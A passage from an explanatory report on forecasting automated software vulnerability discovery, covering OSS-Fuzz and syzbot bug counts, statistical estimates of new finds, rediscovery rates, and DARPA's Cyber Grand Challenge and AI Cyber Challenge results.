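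Threatpost's *Google's OSS-Fuzz Finds 1,000 Open Source Bugs* reported OSS-Fuzz's first thousand bugs five months after the service launched. By August 2023, according to Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023), it had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that developers then fixed. Google's latest figures, on its *OSS-Fuzz* project page, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs as of May 2025. Based on these rounded totals, the service found roughly 125 vulnerabilities a month up to August 2023 and 140 a month afterwards.

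A fuzzer can keep finding bugs at a steady rate without improving, because developers keep adding code that contains new mistakes. Arya writes that OSS-Fuzz reports these within a few hours. In code that nobody changes, the same fuzzer finds new bugs less often the longer it runs.

Google's syzkaller, which appeared in 2015, applies coverage feedback to kernels, the core programs of operating systems. It generates sequences of requests to the kernel, whereas AFL generates files. Since 2017, a companion system called syzbot has run syzkaller continuously on Linux and reported the bugs to developers. By 2019 it had reported 2,281 bugs, of which developers had fixed 1,523 (Vyukov, 2019, *syzbot update and open problems*). The total was about 6,000 in November 2023 (Nogikh, 2023, *Syzbot*) and more than 13,500 in December 2025 (Nogikh, 2025, *syzbot ci*).

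These figures are for bugs, and the talks include no count of how many were vulnerabilities. Google's engineers also seem to have changed how they count, since a cumulative total cannot fall, yet Nogikh reported about 17,000 detected findings in 2023 and Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2024) reported about 12,300 a year later in *Syzbot BoF*. A safer comparison is within the 2024 talk, where reports rose from 944 in the first eight months of 2023 to 1,479 in the same months of 2024. Discovery could still be slow, as the median bug took 51 days to find and a quarter took 291 days or more.

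### Inflated claims of novelty

Researchers who design new fuzzers often cite the number of CVEs they obtained as evidence that their tools work. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Fifty-nine of them claimed a total of 662 CVEs. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues chose 35 of those 59 papers at random and looked up all 339 CVEs claimed in them.

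| What the reviewers found | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers acknowledged the flaw | 145 | 43% |
| Details not yet public | 88 | 26% |
| Maintainers ignored the report | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid, such as duplicates and rejected reports | 37 | 11% |

If every hidden case were valid, the share of acknowledged flaws would rise from 43% to 69%. Some of the ignored reports may also describe real bugs, since 14 of them concerned inactive projects. Even so, a CVE number is not proof that a tool found a new vulnerability. One paper listed six CVEs for a single bug that the maintainers never acknowledged. Another claimed seven vulnerabilities in major browser engines, although the developers had rejected all seven reports, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

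Schloegel and colleagues also examined eight papers in detail and could not fully reproduce their claims. The FuzzJIT paper reported that its fuzzer for browser engines reached 16% to 33% more code than a rival tool, but in the reruns it reached 2% to 12% less. MemLock, which looks for excessive memory use, produced far more "unique crashes" than AFL on three programs, but when the reviewers traced the crashes to their causes, MemLock had found three bugs and AFL four. The reviewers picked these eight papers because something in them had caught their attention, so the papers are probably worse than average. But weak evidence was common across the whole sample, and 63% of the 150 papers used no statistical test, even though two runs of the same fuzzer can give quite different results.

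Forecasters who accepted such papers' claims without checking them would have dated the advance over existing tools too early, perhaps more than once. The evidence for the bugs AFL and syzkaller found is stronger, because many people outside the original projects used the tools or checked their findings.

### What seven years of fuzzing missed

GStreamer is software that opens audio and video files on many Linux computers. *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024, after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzz targets, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they reached about 19% of its code, compared with 93% for bzip2, a compression library.

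These 29 flaws are weak evidence that fuzzing had reached its limits, because most of GStreamer had hardly been fuzzed. GitHub's researcher partly blames developers who sign up for Google's fuzzing service and then wrongly assume that Google is protecting them. The service cannot even build some projects, so it does not fuzz them at all.

Better coverage did not always help. The fuzz targets for Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, reached about 60% of its code, but the researcher found a critical flaw in a component, DjVuLibre. Ubuntu's document viewer included this component by default, but OSS-Fuzz's version of the software left it out. Other flaws survive in code that fuzzers reach. In a made-up example from the same article, a fuzzer runs a function 1,910 times without a failure, although one value would make it divide by zero. Some flaws need enormous inputs or a long time to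 trigger. One took 12 hours, while fuzzers usually stop each run after a few milliseconds.

Code coverage figures are public before new flaws are found, so they could help show where those flaws remain, but they are less useful for predicting when someone will find them. OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of a project's code on average in 2023, so low coverage was normal, and GStreamer's flaws had gone unreported for years even though its coverage was low.

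### Language models write the fuzz targets

Language models could help with the shortage of fuzz targets, because writing a target is a small programming task. In 2023 Google tested a model that wrote targets for code existing ones did not reach. In one project, coverage rose from 38% to 69%. For OpenSSL, the model wrote a target that rediscovered a 2022 flaw in code OSS-Fuzz had not reached. Google acknowledged that the flaw was not new, but took the result as a sign that higher coverage would reveal more vulnerabilities that fuzzing was missing.

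That prediction came true. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found with AI-written or AI-improved fuzz targets, in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades. Google reported it in September 2024, thirteen months after publishing the rediscovery, and believed that the existing human-written targets could not have found it. Another was in a function that already had a human-written target, so the gain did not come only from reaching code that had never been fuzzed.

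In this case, unlike with Heartbleed, rediscovery came before discovery. The rediscovered flaw was evidence that the models had removed a specific obstacle, lack of coverage, that also existed in many other programs. But Google had given no number or deadline, and its prediction was fairly safe for a service already finding more than a hundred vulnerabilities a month.

The AI-written targets also added little to the total at first. OSS-Fuzz's count rose by roughly a thousand between the two announcements, so the 26 finds were only about 3% of the increase. Google's list of bugs found with these targets still had only 30 entries in May 2026, though the company may have stopped updating it. A separate project, FuzzingBrain, reached the same number in two weeks. *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that the project generated 472 targets for 58 Chromium-related libraries and that its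 researchers filed 30 vulnerabilities with the developers.

By then AI agents were also finding flaws that fuzzers had missed. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) still argued that Google should keep fuzzing, because it raises almost no false alarms and most large projects cannot afford continuous scanning with the best models.

### Whether automation had reached level 5

A fuzzer reports a flaw only when a check fails, and people decide beforehand what to check. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java library that many companies used, became public in December 2021. About a week later, Google announced improvements to OSS-Fuzz for catching it. People had to discover the flaw before they could add a check that would recognise it.

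Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, are clearer examples of a new class. Processors save time by working ahead, then discard any results they don't need. Several research groups independently realised that the discarded work affects the timing of later operations, which can reveal secret data. No memory-error detector would have reported these flaws, because the programs still gave correct results. *Testing for Vulnerabilities* (Williamson, 2023), a lecture by a Project Zero researcher, describes a vulnerability as a counterexample to a security property and cites Spectre and Meltdown as a case where people thought of new properties.

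A side channel is an unintended way for information to leak, for instance through the time an operation takes. Once people knew what to look for, they could automate part of the search. In 2021 researchers in Germany presented Osiris, a fuzzer that generates short sequences of processor instructions and measures whether some affect the timing of others. It found four previously unknown side channels in Intel and AMD processors.

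Whether Osiris reached level 5 depends on how narrowly one defines a class. Each of the four channels was a new way to leak information and could reasonably be called a new technique. But Osiris was built to look for differences in timing, and people had known for decades that timing can reveal secrets. On a broader definition, the channels were new members of a known class, which is level 4. Osiris would have fulfilled a 2018 forecast that automated search would find a new processor side channel within four years, but not a forecast that it would find something as unfamiliar as Spectre had been.

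## How often a search finds something new: the statistics, 2005–2023

Fuzzers repeat the same kind of test millions of times, so their results suit statistical analysis. Researchers have used these and other records to estimate how likely a search is to find something new, how much effort it will take to find the next flaw, and how often two searchers find the same flaw.

### Counting what has appeared only once

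Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist who studies fuzzing, noticed that software testing resembles an ecologist's search for new species. Suppose an ecologist catches moths in a light trap. On the first night, almost every moth belongs to a species not yet on the ecologist's list. After a month, most are familiar, and the ecologist wants to know the chance that the next moth will belong to a new species. Ecologists had worked on such questions for over thirty years, and Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied their methods to software. Each generated input corresponds to a moth, and its species is what the program does in response, such as running a certain piece of code or crashing in a certain way.

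The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate. According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes. It is a single division:

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far, and f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. If any given input had come last, its behaviour would have been new only if no other input had shown it, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

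Suppose a fuzzer has run 1,000,000 inputs and 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer should find a new behaviour after about 50 seconds on average. The tester does not need to know how many behaviours the program has in total.

If no error has appeared so far, the first one would be a new behaviour. The estimate is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. The bound can be very loose because most new behaviours are harmless. In the example, it would allow more than 1,700 errors a day even if the program has none.

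*STADS* supports its estimate with a proof that the mean squared error is less than 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. With a million inputs, this guarantees a typical error below 0.001, but that bound is fifty times the estimate in the example. The method seems to do much better than its guarantee in practice, but someone forecasting rare events should not rely on the guarantee alone.

The estimate also assumes that the inputs are independent random draws from a source that stays the same. AFL breaks this assumption by design, because it creates new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new code, so one discovery can make several others more likely. An estimate made just before such a discovery will be too low for the inputs that follow. Developers also change the program while the fuzzer is running. A tester can recalculate every hour to account for these changes, but someone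 forecasting a year ahead has to make the estimate before they happen.

### Buying a first find

Suppose each run of a tool has a chance p of finding a new flaw. A run fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is 0.001, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 3,000 runs, it is 95%. A tool with p = 0.01 reaches 63% after 100 runs.

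A first find can therefore come from more runs as well as from a better tool, and someone who hears only that "the tool found a new flaw" cannot tell which happened. The same is true of a language model whose owner pays for more attempts. If 1,000 teams each try the weaker tool once, there is also a 63% chance that at least one of them finds a new flaw, and the teams that fail will probably not publish anything. Forecasting a first find therefore requires forecasting, in part, how much people will spend on looking.

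The formula is too optimistic when the runs are not independent. Suppose a tool has a 0.2% chance per run of finding a flaw in half of all programs and no chance in the other half. Its average chance is still 0.1% per run. But 1,000 runs on one program picked at random find a flaw only 43% of the time, and more runs can never raise this above 50%.

### Known flaws get cheaper faster than new ones

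Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) cites an argument that testing a large system soon yields less once the most obvious bugs are gone. Böhme and Falk (2020) quantified the diminishing returns of fuzzing in a paper subtitled *On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But finding more flaws in the original time may require doubling the number of machines for each additional flaw.

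An invented program with twenty flaws shows how adding machines can greatly speed up the rediscovery of known flaws yet turn up few new ones. The easiest flaw turns up once in 1,000 inputs on average, and each flaw after that is half as likely to turn up as the one before. Finding the first flaw therefore takes about 1,000 inputs, the tenth 512,000 and the twentieth 524 million. Each doubling of the inputs adds roughly one flaw, so ten times as many inputs add only about three. But ten times as many machines can find the first ten flaws again in a tenth of the time.

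Böhme and Falk based their result on more than four years of computing time and almost 300 open-source programs, tested with libFuzzer and AFL. They ran 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz for six hours each and repeated every run four times. They also ran 25 programs that each contained at least one known vulnerability, with twenty repetitions. For these 25 programs, a straight line relating vulnerabilities found to the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation. Some programs did worse than the line. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

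The evidence is weaker than the amount of computing suggests. Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by dividing the times recorded on single machines by the number of machines. Doubling the machines therefore always halves the time, so the experiments could not have contradicted that part of the result. The method also assumes that the machines share every discovery immediately. In a small separate trial, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share discoveries did little better than 32 blind ones.

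The other half of the result, that each additional flaw takes more machines to find, was a real finding. But the researchers already knew about the vulnerabilities they counted, so these were level 2 finds. The fuzzers had no access to the answers, so it is reasonable to expect unreported flaws to follow the same pattern. The explanation, that a few flaws are very easy to trigger and a great many are very hard, is less certain. Böhme and Falk inferred it from the shape of their results and from a simulation, which they said was not a proof. They also noted that extra machines help much more if only one flaw is left or if all the remaining flaws are equally hard to find.

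The paper illustrates how much computing power it takes to find new bugs with an imaginary case in which Google is running a fuzzer on 25,000 machines and has stopped finding any. Google then uses 100 times as many machines, or 2.5 million, for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. To find five more in a month, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines. The paper also estimates that an attacker with only twice Google's machines would have about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug. That seems too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

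Speed on known flaws can therefore mislead a forecaster. Suppose a new version of a fuzzer finds every flaw in a standard test set ten times faster. This is a real improvement, and Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers this way. But in the invented program above, the new version would find only about three more flaws in the same time, not ten times as many. In a program that nobody has fuzzed, though, most of the easy flaws are still there, and a short search can find many of them, as OSS-Fuzz did within hours of starting on ImageMagick.

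### Quiet spells and sudden bursts

For one program in these experiments, the text-processing library libxml2, the amount of code that AFL reached suddenly began to rise faster, so Böhme and Falk kept AFL running for 90 days. They found two phases, each close to a straight line but with different slopes. A forecast made from the first phase would have been too low.

Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), found much the same on a larger scale. They collected 23,907 bug reports from 316 projects, dated from May 2016 to October 2020. In many of the projects with more than 200 bugs, long slow periods alternated with short bursts of discovery.

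They suggest two causes for the bursts and quiet periods. Coverage-guided fuzzers build on inputs that reach new code, so a single input that gets past a difficult check can open up a region of untested code. OSS-Fuzz also gives more computing power to fuzz targets that are currently reaching new code, which makes the bursts steeper and the quiet periods flatter.

A third cause may be bugs that hide other bugs. When a program keeps crashing at the same point, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code beyond it. About 11% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for this problem were such "fuzz blockers". Developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 days for other bugs. Once they fix a blocker, the fuzzer can suddenly reach the code behind it.

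Bursts make it hard to extrapolate from a project's recent record. Suppose a fuzzer finds two bugs a month in a project for ten months, 60 in the eleventh and two in the twelfth. A forecaster using the first ten months would expect 24 bugs for the year, but the total is 82. If the bugs arrived independently at a steady rate, a forecast of 24 would usually be wrong by only about five. A forecaster using the last three months would make the opposite mistake and expect 256 bugs the following year.

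Adding up the counts from many projects should smooth the total, because a burst in one project will often coincide with a quiet spell in another. It does not smooth the total when the same cause affects all the projects at once, as a new kind of tool might.

OSS-Fuzz took a median of five days to detect a bug after a developer introduced it. This median excludes bugs that OSS-Fuzz has not found, including any it has missed for seven years, so it does not show that few bugs survive for long.

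A forecast that used CVE numbers to measure OSS-Fuzz's output would have missed nearly all of it, including thousands of memory errors. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of the 23,907 bugs to a CVE number. Some links were probably missing from the CVE records, and many of the bugs could do little more than crash a program.

### When two searchers find the same flaw

Ecologists can also estimate a population by comparing two searches. If two people each find 100 flaws in a program and 10 of these are the same, each has found a tenth of the other's flaws. If each has also found about a tenth of all the flaws, the program has about 1,000. This works only if the two search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if both use the same fuzzer, because their findings will overlap more, and too high if they look for different kinds of flaw.

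Separate searches sometimes find the same flaw. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, and Google (2017) reported another case, involving OSS-Fuzz and an independent researcher. Two studies published in 2017 estimated how often this happens, and their results differ by about a factor of two.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied how often other people found and published the flaws behind 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The group, which they call BUSBY, stood in for a government with a secret stockpile. Ablon explained in a talk that at the end of each year they counted the share of the stockpile that had become public, removed those flaws and carried on with the rest. The median share was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, it was about 40%.

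In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the records of four software projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws studied | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
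| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most of these flaws were of high or critical severity. The figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher, partly because the researchers had counted duplicate reports of some Chrome bugs from Google's fuzzing system as separate discoveries.

The corrected figures may still be too low. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the records include only rediscoveries made before then. OpenSSL's records list only one of Heartbleed's two finders, so it does not appear there as a rediscovery.

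The two studies differ partly because they compare different searchers. Ablon and Bogart compared one private group with the public, and they suggest that the two looked for different flaws with different techniques. Herr and colleagues compared everyone who reported flaws with one another, including Google's fuzzers. Many of these searchers used similar tools on the same popular programs, which makes overlap more likely. The private group also wanted flaws it could exploit, while software companies collect reports of every kind.

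Some of the gap may come from the arithmetic. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years. Under the constant yearly risk they assumed, about 13.5% of flaws would become public within a year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)). That is more than twice their own figure of 5.76%, and close to the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*.

The two figures from Ablon and Bogart are compatible. The estimate of 6.9 years covers only 127 of the exploits and excludes flaws in abandoned software, which may never become public. The 5.76% figure is a median, so a few years with many discoveries barely affect it, and flaws that the group found shortly before a yearly check had little time to become public. The figure is probably too low as an estimate of the chance that someone else will publish a given flaw within a year.

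The most useful result for a forecaster is that overlap is fairly low in both studies, so most flaws that one searcher finds are not reported by anyone else at around the same time. If a new tool's first ten finds match no one else's, that is weak evidence that it can find flaws older tools miss, because we would expect the same from any competent searcher.

### A new tool changes the odds

All these estimates assume that people keep searching in the same way. An ecologist can use light-trap records to estimate how many kinds of moth are still missing from the list, but not how many kinds of beetle live underground. Similarly, the Good–Turing estimate covers only behaviours that the current fuzzer can trigger, so a flaw in code the fuzzer never reaches adds nothing to the estimate, however serious it is.

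Several fuzzing specialists raised this point when Böhme and Falk asked for reactions to their paper. Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a given bug is not fixed, and that better feedback and better ways of changing inputs can reduce the effort "by orders of magnitude". In the four-byte check described in the previous section, for example, feedback cuts the number of tries about four million-fold. A blind fuzzer would need to double its machines 22 times to match that.

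AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* extends the argument to AI. It claims that each more capable model exposes flaws that were previously out of reach, and that this is why fuzzing never "finished" OpenSSL. AISLE is a security company with a commercial interest in this conclusion, but OpenSSL's history is consistent with it. If Google was right that human-written fuzz targets could not have found the flaw it reported in OpenSSL in 2024, a Good–Turing estimate based on those targets would have given that flaw no weight.

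## Contests on planted flaws, 2014–2025

The number of flaws in a real program is unknown, so nobody can say what share of them a tool has missed. Contest organisers therefore plant flaws in programs and count how many the tools find. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two large contests of this kind for systems that work without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in August 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025.

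Planted flaws are hard to place on the novelty scale. If the organisers keep a flaw secret, a tool cannot have prior information about it, so the search resembles level 4. But someone planted the flaw for tools to find, usually where tools could reach it, so it may be no harder to find than a known flaw at level 2.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The contest began with 104 teams. Of these, 28 took part in the qualifying event in June 2015 and seven reached the final, according to slides from ISSISP, a summer school on information security. The qualifier had 131 programs, all written for the contest, according to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015).

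The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA designed for the contest. It had only seven system calls, whereas Linux has hundreds. The competing machines received compiled programs without source code. They had to find flaws, prove them with working exploits and repair their own copies while rivals attacked. DARPA (2016) described the software as "custom, never-before-analyzed", though the organisers modelled some of it on famous flaws. Cromulence's *CROMU 00097* documents one program that imitated Heartbleed.

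The official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours. Dark Reading's *Team with Carnegie Mellon roots wins machine hacking contest* reported that Mayhem won the $2 million first prize despite crashing more than halfway through. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) writes that Mayhem, his team's system, found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. The 33% understates the contribution of symbolic execution, because it often reached a promising part of a program before the fuzzer took over and found the bug.

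According to an IBM blog post (Ionescu, 2016), the machines also found flaws that the programs' creators had not known about. These were technically new discoveries, but nobody used the programs outside the contest. A forecast of when machines will first find new flaws should therefore count only flaws in software that has real users.

### A forecast that came true within days

The organisers of DEF CON, a large hacking conference, invited Mayhem to play against human teams in a contest that started the day after the final. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, said beforehand that any finish "save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. The team above it scored 73,368, and the winners scored 113,555.

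Brumley points out that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast from Mayhem's developer, ForAllSecure, one team member blames technical problems for part of the result. Another recalls that the machines' contest had about 100 programs, mostly of easy to medium difficulty, while the human contest had perhaps a dozen. Mayhem could therefore spread its effort over many simple targets in the machines' contest but not in the human one.

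Brumley also thought people were more creative, because they could invent new classes of attack. By this account, Mayhem could reach level 4 but not level 5.

Anyone could check Walker's specific prediction about Mayhem within days. He also made a broader forecast in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), where he compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight and called it the beginning of a revolution in software security. He gave no date or number, so the forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

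### What followed the win

Automated discovery increased soon after the final, but mostly for reasons other than Mayhem's win, so a forecast of the increase based on that win would have been right largely by luck. Google launched OSS-Fuzz four months after the final, using tools that had existed before Mayhem won.

Mayhem's own published finds came more slowly. The first with a clear date is a flaw in Netflix software that two interns found in 2019, as ForAllSecure reported. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* mentions others in open-source projects such as Das U-Boot, which starts up many small devices. Simonite's *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon* describes a flaw in OpenWRT, which runs on millions of networking devices, and another in a passenger plane's control software. Mayhem found the plane flaw within minutes, and the manufacturer verified and fixed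 it. Companies and armed forces have good reason to keep such finds private, so the public record probably understates what Mayhem found.

By 2020 the Pentagon was confident enough in ForAllSecure to award it a $45 million contract. But Ruoyu Wang, whose team had come third in 2016, told Simonite that many of the hard problems were "nowhere close to being solved". He doubted that software could understand what a program was for.

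In the largest study Brumley's article describes, Mayhem checked 37,391 programs for Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each and produced 250 exploits that would give an attacker control of a command line. Brumley does not date the study, but *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014), from the same laboratory, had already reported 11,687 bugs in Debian programs. The laboratory's tools were therefore finding new bugs in large numbers two years before the contest. The victory was good evidence that the tools could also work quickly and without supervision, but it was not an early sign that they could find new bugs.

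### Why planted flaws can be easier to find

Researchers also plant flaws to compare tools. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) presented a way to insert thousands automatically. The method looks for parts of the input that a program reads but barely uses, and adds code that misuses memory when those parts hold a particular value. One of the resulting test sets, LAVA-M, has 2,265 listed flaws in four small utilities. A fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool together found less than 2% of them.

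Three years later, *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) reported a score of more than 100%, because its fuzzer found every flaw on the list and some that LAVA's makers had inserted but never managed to trigger. Triggering most of the flaws meant passing a comparison with a specific value, so a fuzzer that could pass such comparisons could find nearly all of them. REDQUEEN also found 65 new bugs in other software, so the improvement was real, but a fiftyfold rise in the score is a poor guide to how many more real flaws a tool will find.

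The most direct comparison is *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used more than 80 years of processor time to run eight fuzzers on 20 programs that contained both planted flaws and 50 real flaws with CVE numbers. The fuzzers found many of the planted flaws and none of the real ones. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted flaws lay much closer to the paths that ordinary inputs take through a program.

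*Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) avoids this problem by putting real flaws from past reports back into recent versions of the same programs. Its 118 flaws are more realistic, but they are also public, so a language model, unlike a fuzzer, may have learned about them in training. Test designers therefore have to choose between flaws that may be unrealistic and flaws that the model may remember, and DARPA's second contest tried a compromise.

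### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023. Its systems worked with the source code of real open-source projects and could use language models. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic analysis of the contest, reports that the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and based them on past flaws, so that they would be realistic but absent from any training data. A few of the "planted" flaws were genuine ones that the organisers had come across while preparing the contest or had taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz results.

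Nearly 40 systems competed in the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA (2024) reported that together they found 22 planted flaws in five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. They also found one real bug, in SQLite. Seven teams went on to the final and received $2 million each to improve their systems.

The final ran for about 143 hours. In some challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project, and in others it had six hours to search a recent change to one. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. That input earned up to two points, and a working repair earned up to six. Late submissions were worth less, and a high rate of wrong submissions reduced the score.

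All seven finalists ran fuzzers on many processors at once and combined them with language models. Some used the models only to help the fuzzers, for instance by having the models write starting inputs. Others also had the models read code, pick out likely flaws and write inputs to trigger them.

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, DARPA's programme manager, Carney, put the total cost of running the systems at about $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. DARPA also quoted a cost of $152 per successful task, but the tasks included repairs and other work as well as finding flaws, and several teams could succeed at the same task. The total comes to about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw that the teams found, and about $20,000 for each real flaw that DARPA announced. Neither of these per-flaw figures includes the millions that DARPA paid the teams to develop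 their systems.

### How many flaws the finalists found

DARPA first announced that the finalists had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%. It later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the share found to 86%, according to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The old total still appeared in some places, including DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode from that September. The correction would have changed a forecast of at least 80% from wrong to right.

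Sources also differ on the number of challenges. Carney gives 53, while Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, gives 48. Zhang and colleagues explain that five of the 53 did not count because the organisers had not supplied fuzz targets for them.

The counts of real flaws are harder to reconcile.

| Source | Real flaws | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 18 | Flaws announced in August 2025, 6 in C and 12 in Java |
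| Zhang and colleagues | 25 | Distinct flaws in the contest's records, 10 in C and 15 in Java |
| Woeste | 27 | Candidates that outside engineers reproduced |

The last figure comes from Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an article for OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation that arranged for outside engineers to check the finds. The engineers reproduced all 27 candidates, but not all 27 were new vulnerabilities. Developers had already fixed some, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one that was still unfixed. Others did not count as security problems under the projects' own rules. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any type of error when processing a document, so such errors did not qualify.

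Woeste gives no total for the finds that maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, and it could be well below 18. Of the 25 real flaws that Zhang and colleagues list, 13 are in two Java projects, POI and the PDF library PDFBox. Fourteen of the 15 Java flaws made a program run out of memory or of the stack space it needs for nested calls. Such failures can be serious on a server that accepts files from strangers, but many maintainers treat them as ordinary bugs.

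A prediction that the final would produce "at least 20 real vulnerabilities" would have been false by DARPA's count and true by both later counts. It might well have been false by the maintainers' judgement.

### What decided the scores

Differences in reliability explain much of the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring to the end of the final, while the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori, which came third, stopped working partway through. Theori would have come second without its penalties for inaccurate submissions. The last-placed system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed.

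Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer after the contest to test how hard the planted flaws were to find. It found 34 of the 63, or 54%. They estimate that a system that only applied such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The comparison favours the fuzzer because they ran it for up to six hours only on fuzz targets that could reach a planted flaw, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs detected it. The contest systems had to work out where to search, sometimes among dozens of targets.

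The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Many of the Java flaws were hard for fuzzers because they required input in a complicated format, or caused a program to slow down or use too much memory. The organisers had also made some of the C flaws easy to find so that they could test how well the systems repaired them.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models. Their best evidence is that FuzzingBrain, which added only language models to basic fuzzing, found several of the 22. In most other cases, the logs were too incomplete to identify which method had found the flaw. The fuzzer found 34 flaws, which brings the total to 56. The teams found only 54, so all seven systems seem to have missed two flaws that the fuzzer found.

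Spending on language models was a poor guide to how many points a team earned for finding flaws.

| Team | Computing | Language models | Points for finds in C | Points for finds in Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | 31.0 | 21.3 |
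| FuzzingBrain | $63,200 | $12,200 | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and spent almost nothing on language models, yet came second for finding flaws. Most of its points came from C, where fuzzing works well. Theori and FuzzingBrain, which relied more on language models, did better in Java. The Java scores are also the fairer comparison, because the organisers released nearly all the Java flaws before most of the breakdowns.

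The headline figure of 86% is therefore weak evidence of the advance over existing tools. The 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, 35% of the total, are better evidence, but even they may overstate the advance on real software. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that directed the system to a particular change to the code. The changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, which greatly narrowed the search.

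### Whether better scores predicted real finds

The share of planted flaws that the systems found rose from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final, and the number of real flaws that DARPA announced rose from 1 to 18. A lot else changed between the two rounds, so these increases don't establish that scores on planted flaws predict real discoveries.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
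| Competing systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Projects | 5 | 28 |
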